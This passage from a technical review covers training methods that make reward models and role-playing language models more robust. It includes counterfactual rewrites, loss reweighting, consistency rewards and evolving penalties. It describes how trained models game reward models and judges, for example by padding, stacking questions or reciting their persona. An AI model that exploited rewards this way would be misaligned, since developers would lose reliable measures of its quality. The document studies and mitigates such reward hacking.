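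In the ablations, training on rewrites without ties gave the worst results of any Crome variant. Ties with an unrelated question worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, they did worse than ties in which the language model rewrote the rejected reply to match the preferred reply's content but kept the rejected reply's style. No variant used ties without the rewrites, so the ablations do not show how much the rewrites contribute.

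Replacing Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, an open model, cut the advantage over RRM from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Losing half or more of the advantage suggests that the language model's knowledge matters a great deal, though Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining advantage as a sign that the method does not depend only on that knowledge.

They also tested how Crome affects the replies a user would receive. A Gemma model wrote several replies to each prompt, and a reward model picked one. When the reward models chose from 32 replies, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 21.9%, and the rest were ties. No people judged the replies, and GPT-4 was told to put content before style and length, which is also Crome's aim.

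On harmful requests, choosing from more replies made the results less safe with every reward model. As the number of replies rose from 2 to 32, the share of successful attacks rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model. Crome's better training data slowed the increase, but the share still rose from 32.2% to 39.4%.

### Whether the attributes are causes

Crome's attributes are the ones a language model rates as important. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in the conference version of the paper, describing the attributes as proxies that the language model considers causally relevant. These ratings are often sensible. For example, formatting matters when a user asks for a table, although a fixed list of biases would count it as spurious.

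The attributes also overlap. Gemini was prompted for "mutually exclusive" attributes, but in the global warming example it listed an explanation of how each cause leads to warming under accuracy, completeness and clarity. Removing that explanation therefore affects all three. A reward model can still learn from the pair that the explanation is valuable, but not which attribute makes it valuable.

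The paper's theorem proves that a reward model can recover the true causes even when there are many spurious features, but it assumes that each edit changes exactly one causal attribute and no spurious ones. Srivastava and colleagues added the ties because real edits do change spurious features, such as length.

The ties may not fully solve this problem either, because a reward model could learn to ignore formatting only when a reply is off topic and still favour lists among relevant replies. Srivastava and colleagues say the ties teach the model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. The reWordBench results suggest that Crome also reduces sensitivity to surface features in relevant replies, but they don't show that the named attributes cause people to prefer a reply. For that, people would have to compare the original and edited replies and say which qualities had changed.

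### How minimal the edits are

He and colleagues tested the quality of such rewrites more directly. Their method, RewardExplainer, trains a language model to describe features that a reward model favours, such as a direct answer. To test a description, another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the description is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

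Two language models rated the edits for 50 pairs of replies on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant a minimal edit that changed only the intended feature. "Guided" editing first identifies the relevant phrases in the reply, and discards features that do not distinguish the two replies.

| Editing method | Adding a feature | Removing a feature |
|---|---|---|
| random edit | 3.2–3.3 | 1.8–4.2 |
| direct instruction | 9.4 | 8.0–8.4 |
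| guided | 9.5–9.6 | 9.2–9.3 |

Removing a feature is harder than adding one, and guidance helps mostly with removal. However, these averages do not show what share of edits changed something else, and the judges came from the same company as the model that wrote the edits.

The published examples suggest that side effects are common. Of six edits presented as representative, three changed more than the intended feature. One was supposed to add a request for clarification to a reply about waves, but also deleted a question about the moon. Another turned "system" into "systems", and a third reordered most of a reply.

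Even an edit of a few words can be hard to interpret. One reply stated that cattle have wings but cannot naturally fly. The language model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start to make the reply more direct, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The score may have risen because the reply was more direct or because it stated the correct answer more clearly.

Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrite each reply twice to reduce errors introduced by the rewriting model. For example, a language model first adds jargon to a reply, then rewrites the result without it. They compare the two rewrites with each other, so any unintended changes the model tends to make should appear in both. Crome compares a rewrite with its original, but it makes some replies better and others worse, so the reward model cannot simply learn that rewrites are bad.

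Imperfect edits can still be useful. He and colleagues added superficial features, such as padding or a more confident tone, to rejected replies and trained reward models to keep preferring the other reply. For one model, RM-Mistral-7B, they started with 500 pairs for each of six features, and only 775 edited pairs, about a quarter, passed the checks. The checks also removed pairs for reasons other than faulty edits, such as a preferred reply that already had the feature.

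Training on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficial tricks, from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same number of ordinary pairs alone raised it to 76.2%, so the edits account for a small part of the gain. The edits account for most of the gain on a second test of bias, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5% with them and to 70.1% without them.

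### Using edits to find unreliable pairs

A faulty rewrite does less harm if the reward model never trains on it. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits only to find which pairs of replies the reward model currently scores by surface features. Fixed rules remove formatting, filler, repetition and overconfident phrases from the preferred reply. If the preferred reply's score lead over the rejected reply then shrinks, the pair gets less weight in training.

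An edit must keep at least 55% of the reply's tokens, or 85% for mathematics and 75% for code, where all numbers must also stay the same. A pair with no valid edit keeps its full weight. These checks take little compute but do not test meaning. For example, changing "I am not a vegetarian" to "I am a vegetarian" would keep four of the five words and pass the 55% check.

For each pair, the program computes a sensitivity

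s = average change in the lead + μ × share of edits that reverse the preference

where μ sets the penalty for reversals. It then multiplies the pair's ordinary loss by

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If removing the bullet points from the preferred reply cuts its lead from 0.8 to 0.3, s is 0.5 and the pair gets half weight. If removing them puts the preferred reply behind by 0.4, the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1. The program repeats the calculation throughout training because the reward model's scoring changes.

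The table shows accuracy for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B. RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are further tests of choosing the better reply.

| Training | RM-Bench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 69.0% | 83.2% | 63.5% |
| DynaCF | 73.1% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| DynaCF, also training on the edited replies | 71.8% | 84.5% | 65.1% |
| weights computed once, before training | 66.4% | – | – |

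DynaCF raised accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions from 65.5% to 71.2%, a clear gain on conversation that Crome did not show. The larger Qwen3-8B improved less, by 2.0 points on RM-Bench and 0.1 on RewardBench 2. Scoring the edited replies slowed training by about an eighth.

Training on the edited replies as additional preferred replies made the results worse, perhaps because some edits had damaged the content. A bad edit in DynaCF can only reduce the influence of a genuine preference, whereas in Crome it becomes a wrongly labelled example. But Crome can address biases that nobody has written a rule for. The two studies used different base models and training data, so their gains are not directly comparable.

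### Why near-identical pairs suit reward models better than generators

Suppose a reward model scores a reply by adding up its features fₖ, each with a weight wₖ. A preference pair then changes each weight in proportion to

fₖ(y⁺) − fₖ(y⁻)

A reward model trained on pairs of replies learns only from the differences between them. If one reply is "For dinner I had tofu with rice" and the other has "steak" in place of "tofu", they have the same length, style and grammar, so the model can learn only from the difference between tofu and steak. In an ordinary pair, the better reply may also be longer, in which case the model also learns to favour length. This is also why a few mislabelled pairs with identical wording taught a reward model to prefer bold text so strongly.

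A reward model can lower the score of "steak" without raising any other score. When a generator trains on the same pair with DPO, any probability taken from "steak" has to go to other words. The generator also learns to write every word, so the penalty covers "with rice" after "steak". The network's internal states at those words are nearly the same as after "tofu", so the penalty can also lower the probability of the preferred reply, an effect called likelihood displacement.

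Reward models also share internal states between replies, so training on one pair can change the scores of other replies. But if the scores of all replies to a question fall by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, whereas a generator can't lower the probabilities of all replies at once because they must sum to one.

It is safer to train the reward model on the rewrites and use it to score the generator's own replies, as Zhang did with artificial faults in task bots. In the 2025 experiments by Srivastava and colleagues, the reward model only chose among finished replies, and the generator was not trained. The conference version also reports higher win rates for generators trained by DPO using Crome. A direct test would compare a generator trained on the rewritten pairs with one trained on its own replies, ranked by a reward model trained on those pairs.

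## Penalising broken character in long conversations

A model that plays a character must stay in role for dozens of turns, and every reply can add facts that later replies must not contradict. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used a consistency score as the reward for training such models. Their models simulate patients in therapy, students, and strangers making small talk. Developers use simulated people to train and test AI counsellors and tutors, but a simulated patient with depression may cheer up after a few turns, and a simulated student may adopt whatever learning style is easiest to teach.

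After training, the models stayed in character far better, as scored by the same judge model that supplied the reward. However, the judge makes mistakes, and some common measures of consistency are highest for characters who mention their own description at every opportunity.

### Three ways to measure consistency

Let P be the persona, or character description, and r₁ … r_T the character's lines. J(a, b) is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if a and b are consistent and 0 if they conflict. Two of the measures are

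persona consistency = (1/T) Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

line consistency = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{t≥2} min_{i<t} J(rᵢ, rₜ)

The first is the share of lines that fit the persona. The second uses a minimum, so a line fails if it conflicts with even one earlier line. If a character says "I am a vegetarian" in line 2 and "I had steak" in line 30, line 30 fails even if it fits the other 28 earlier lines.

The judge is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For persona consistency, it reads the persona and a single line without the rest of the conversation, writes one sentence of reasoning and answers YES or NO. For line consistency, it reads the whole conversation so far and lists the numbers of any earlier lines that clearly conflict with the new one. A program discards the numbers of the other speaker's lines. Listing the conflicts together takes one call per line instead of one for every pair of lines.

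For the third measure, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona. The simulated person answers them after each line, and the score is the share of correct answers. But the model playing that person sees the persona again when it answers, so it could get full marks by looking up the answers, even if it broke character in the conversation.

Line consistency can also be misleading. In longer conversations, it rose for two of the three models tested while their persona consistency fell. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that out-of-character lines tend to be consistent with one another. They therefore used only persona consistency as the reward.

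### From a conflicting line to an update

In one of the published conversations, the model plays Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. When his partner asks what brings him to the area, he says he is from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue. The judge notes that neither claim fits his background and answers YES to indicate a contradiction.

In training, such a line earns a reward of 0. The reinforcement learning method, PPO, compares this with the reward that a second network predicted. If the prediction was 0.6 and we ignore later lines, the advantage is −0.6, and the update moves the parameters in the direction

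−0.6 ∇log p(line)

This is the raw log-probability penalty at 60% of full strength. A line that passes gets a reward of 1, so its advantage is +0.4 and its tokens become more likely.

Ethan then describes a cliff rescue, which the judge also flags. His next three lines are about his work for the same non-profit organisation. They build on the original mistake, since the persona gives him a different job, but the judge passes them because they suit someone who loves nature. They would therefore still earn the full reward.

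### Results for chat partners, students and patients

Abdulhai and colleagues first used three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, to generate about 39,000 lines of dialogue. They trained Llama to maximise the likelihood of these lines, then continued training it with either PPO or KTO, the earlier method for replies labelled good or bad. They tested each version on 40 new conversations of 10 to 60 lines. The table shows each version's persona consistency.

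| Role | Original Llama | Likelihood training | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat partner | 61.9% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| student | 82.4% | 82.6% | 58.5% | 99.4% |
| patient | 65.7% | 56.1% | 33.9% | 90.4% |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the chat partner's gain. Gemma and Mistral had stayed in character much better than Llama in small talk, so their lines were probably good examples to copy. For the student and the patient, imitation did not help, and the improvement came from PPO. KTO also trained on bad lines but made both roles worse, so negative examples alone were not enough. PPO scores new lines from the model being trained, while KTO used existing ones. PPO also rewards good lines, and no experiment separated that effect from the penalty.

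The model playing the patient still drifted out of character after PPO training. Its persona consistency fell from 95% in ten-line conversations to 88% in sixty-line ones, while the original model's fell from 74% to 57%. Larger models also had trouble staying in character. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B scored at least 97% as chat partners but only 64% and 46% as patients. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that training assistants to be helpful makes them too cheerful to play someone who is depressed.

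Thirty people checked the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time on average, and they agreed with one another 73% of the time. (The study's text gives slightly lower figures than its tables, but the judge's agreement is higher in both.) Agreement on persona consistency was 75% for small talk and about 90% for the other roles. On the question-and-answer measure for small talk, it was 50%, no better than chance.

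People also rated 30 samples from the trained models. Abdulhai and colleagues say these ratings support the reported improvement but do not report the scores. The estimated size of the gain therefore depends on the judge the models were trained to satisfy.

### When the judge penalises good lines

Some of the judge's errors are plain slips. One simulated student likes to connect ideas from different subjects and links Zeus to Greek tragedy and philosophy. In its reasoning, the judge treats the student's lines as suiting this style, but its final answer counts three of the five as contradictions.

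The judge makes a more serious error with Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind humour. In his fifth reply to a therapist's gentle questions, he admits he is afraid people will find out he is "not as put together as I pretend to be". The judge marks this as inconsistent because Henry is supposed to be reluctant to express emotions, but in therapy such an admission would count as progress. Penalising such lines teaches a simulated patient never to open up, which makes it less useful for testing whether a counsellor can help. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of this kind.

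The training did little harm to general ability. On AlpacaEval 2, the trained model won 22.5% of comparisons and the original 22.9%. GPT-4o-mini gave the trained patient 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. Rigid training might explain these low scores, but there are no scores for the original model to compare them with.

### Good examples and preference pairs in PersonaArena

Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) separated imitation from preference training more clearly in *PersonaArena*. They built 1,000 personas from blog posts and had models play them in simulated scenes, such as a haircut with a friend. Three judge models scored each scene on eight qualities, including coherence and emotional expression, and a fourth settled large disagreements.

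The 50 best scenes were split into 1,228 examples for likelihood training. The 665 preference pairs for DPO came from 50 pairs of scenes in which two models had played the same persona and received very different scores. Qwen3-8B was trained first on the examples and then on the preference pairs.

Training on good examples raised the model's average score in new scenes by 22.0%, and DPO raised it by a further 5.2%, for a total of 27.8%. About four-fifths of the gain came from imitating the good examples. The split differed on two outside tests.

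| Test | Original | After good examples | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaGym, overall | 3.66 | 3.88 | 4.09 |
| PersonaGym, persona consistency | 3.75 | 3.88 | 4.25 |
| RoleBench, win rate | 0% | 28.6% | 37.1% |

DPO raised PersonaGym's consistency score almost three times as much as the good examples did. This suggests that comparing good and bad replies helps more with consistency than with role-playing in general. RoleBench provides little further evidence for DPO, because DPO's lead there may be only three wins. The win rates are all multiples of 1/35, which is consistent with 35 comparisons.

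Shi and colleagues did not train a version only to maximise the likelihood of the preferred replies, so even the gain from DPO may come partly from learning those replies rather than from the penalty. The preferred and rejected labels also seem to be based on scores for whole scenes, so some rejected lines may have been as good as the preferred ones.

### A generic reply as the negative example

In *CRPO*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of one kind of negative example, a reply that the model writes without seeing the character description. They added this reply because GRPO, their starting point, makes the best reply in a group more likely even if all of them sound like a generic assistant.

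Suppose three in-character replies score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for style. Their average is 0.5, so training makes the third one less likely. Adding a generic reply that scores 0.1 lowers the average to 0.4. Training then penalises only the generic reply, because the third reply's score equals the average.

Training Qwen3-8B with the full method on 650 examples from the role-playing benchmark CharacterBench raised its average score on the benchmark from 3.70 to 4.04. Without the generic reply as a negative example, the score rose to 3.94, so the reply accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.34-point gain. Two other changes to GRPO also contributed. Using more than one generic reply brought no further benefit.

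However, the characters became less engaging. Qwen3-8B's engagement score fell from 3.27 to 3.13, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 3.32 to 2.79. Without the generic reply, Qwen3-8B scored even lower, at 3.03, so the reply did not cause the drop, at least for that model. In a blind comparison across 100 sessions, four experts preferred CRPO to other methods.

### Adding penalties as new faults appear

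A fixed penalty covers only the faults that its designers foresaw. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model look for new faults during training. Their method, Dynalize, trains a model to act as a counsellor. A reward model that learned from psychologists' preferences supplies the main score, and the total is

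reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Every five training steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent replies and their scores. It looks for a flaw that the reward model seems to reward and that appears in replies to at least two prompts. It then writes a name and description for the flaw, which joins a list of penalties unless a second check finds that it is a duplicate. A smaller model tests every new reply against the whole list. A penalty is removed once no sampled reply triggers it.

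At step 37, for example, the list gained "stacked multi-part questions", meaning two or more questions in one turn. Suppose five replies to a patient score 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the first stacks questions. Without the penalty, its score is 0.3 above the average, so training would make it more likely. The penalty lowers its score to 0.7 and the average to 0.8, so training makes that reply less likely.

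If all five replies stack questions, the penalty has no effect, because it lowers every reward and the average by 0.5, so the gap between each reward and the average stays the same. Trainers therefore have to introduce a penalty while some replies still avoid the fault.

Without penalties, the faults became more common during training. By the end, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and more than 90% had at least one of the 20 faults that Dynalize had found. The average reply had more than four of these faults, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize.

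Baldo and colleagues evaluated both versions on MindEval, in which a language model plays 50 patients and a judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6. The main judge was GLM 5.2. Because it had also written the penalties, two other models rated the same conversations.

| Judge | Reward model only, best point | Reward model only, end | Dynalize, best point | Dynalize, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
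| Kimi-K3 | 3.85 | 3.59 | 4.13 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.90 | 3.40 | 4.13 | 4.04 |

All three automated judges favoured Dynalize, so the improvement goes beyond the training reward, although no people rated the conversations. Much of Dynalize's lead at the end exists because ordinary training got worse after its best point. At that point, ordinary training scored only 0.23 to 0.28 points below Dynalize at its best. The largest gain, from 2.52 to 3.66, was in the criterion closest to the penalties, which covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure. The other four criteria rose by 0.19 to 0.35.

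The list also contained near-duplicates despite the check. Five of the 20 penalties were for explaining, unprompted, why a symptom matters or a technique works. If all five were active at once, a response could lose 2.5 points for one short lecture, while the reward model's average score was about 1.

Training on longer exchanges did not remove the need for penalties. In another experiment, the counsellor wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model had access to the earlier ones. Without penalties, MindEval scores again rose and then fell. Dynalize again found stacked questions, along with "inflated praise", such as calling an ordinary remark "wonderful" or "powerful".

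Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply had one of the known faults. The counsellor then developed mostly different faults, including abrupt sign-offs such as "Night." The methods in the previous section may have the same problem, since a reward model trained to penalise known faults may still reward new ones.

### Characters that recite their persona

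One conversation published by Abdulhai and colleagues has a perfect score for persona consistency. The character, a social work student called Anaís, talks about connecting people or cultures through food in all five of her lines. The judge reads each line separately, so it cannot detect the repetition. It is also instructed to flag any line whose intention does not fit the persona, so mentioning the persona is a safe choice.

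In *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, Shin, Lee and Lim (2026) found that models do this even without such a reward. They gave four models, including GPT-4.1, either a full persona, only the facts relevant to the partner's last remark, or no persona. Models given more irrelevant facts worked more of them into their replies. When a partner asked about knitting, for instance, Llama 3.1 also brought up its character's tattoos.

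Common measures give higher scores to models that recite their persona. When the partner's remark had nothing to do with the persona, a score from a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI was 0.92 with the full persona and 0.11 with none. The best reply in that situation may not mention the persona, but a developer who used the score as a reward would teach the model to recite it anyway.

Shin and colleagues reduce overuse of the persona without training. They record the model's internal activations for prompts with the full persona and for the same prompts with only the relevant facts. The average difference represents the model's tendency to use the whole persona, and they subtract a multiple of it from one layer's activations while the model writes. On Persona-Chat conversations, their measure of overuse fell from 0.92 to 0.74 for Llama 3.1. In 76% of comparisons, people judged that the new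 replies used the persona more appropriately than the ordinary ones.

A penalty for overuse would need a measure that also detects when a character leaves out something relevant. Shin and colleagues propose one that compares the topics of the reply with those of the partner's last remark. Its correlation with human judgement was only 0.09, though the older measures reached at most 0.03. A correlation of 0.09 is too weak for the measure to be used as a reward, and the measure also gives a lower score to a reply that changes the subject naturally.
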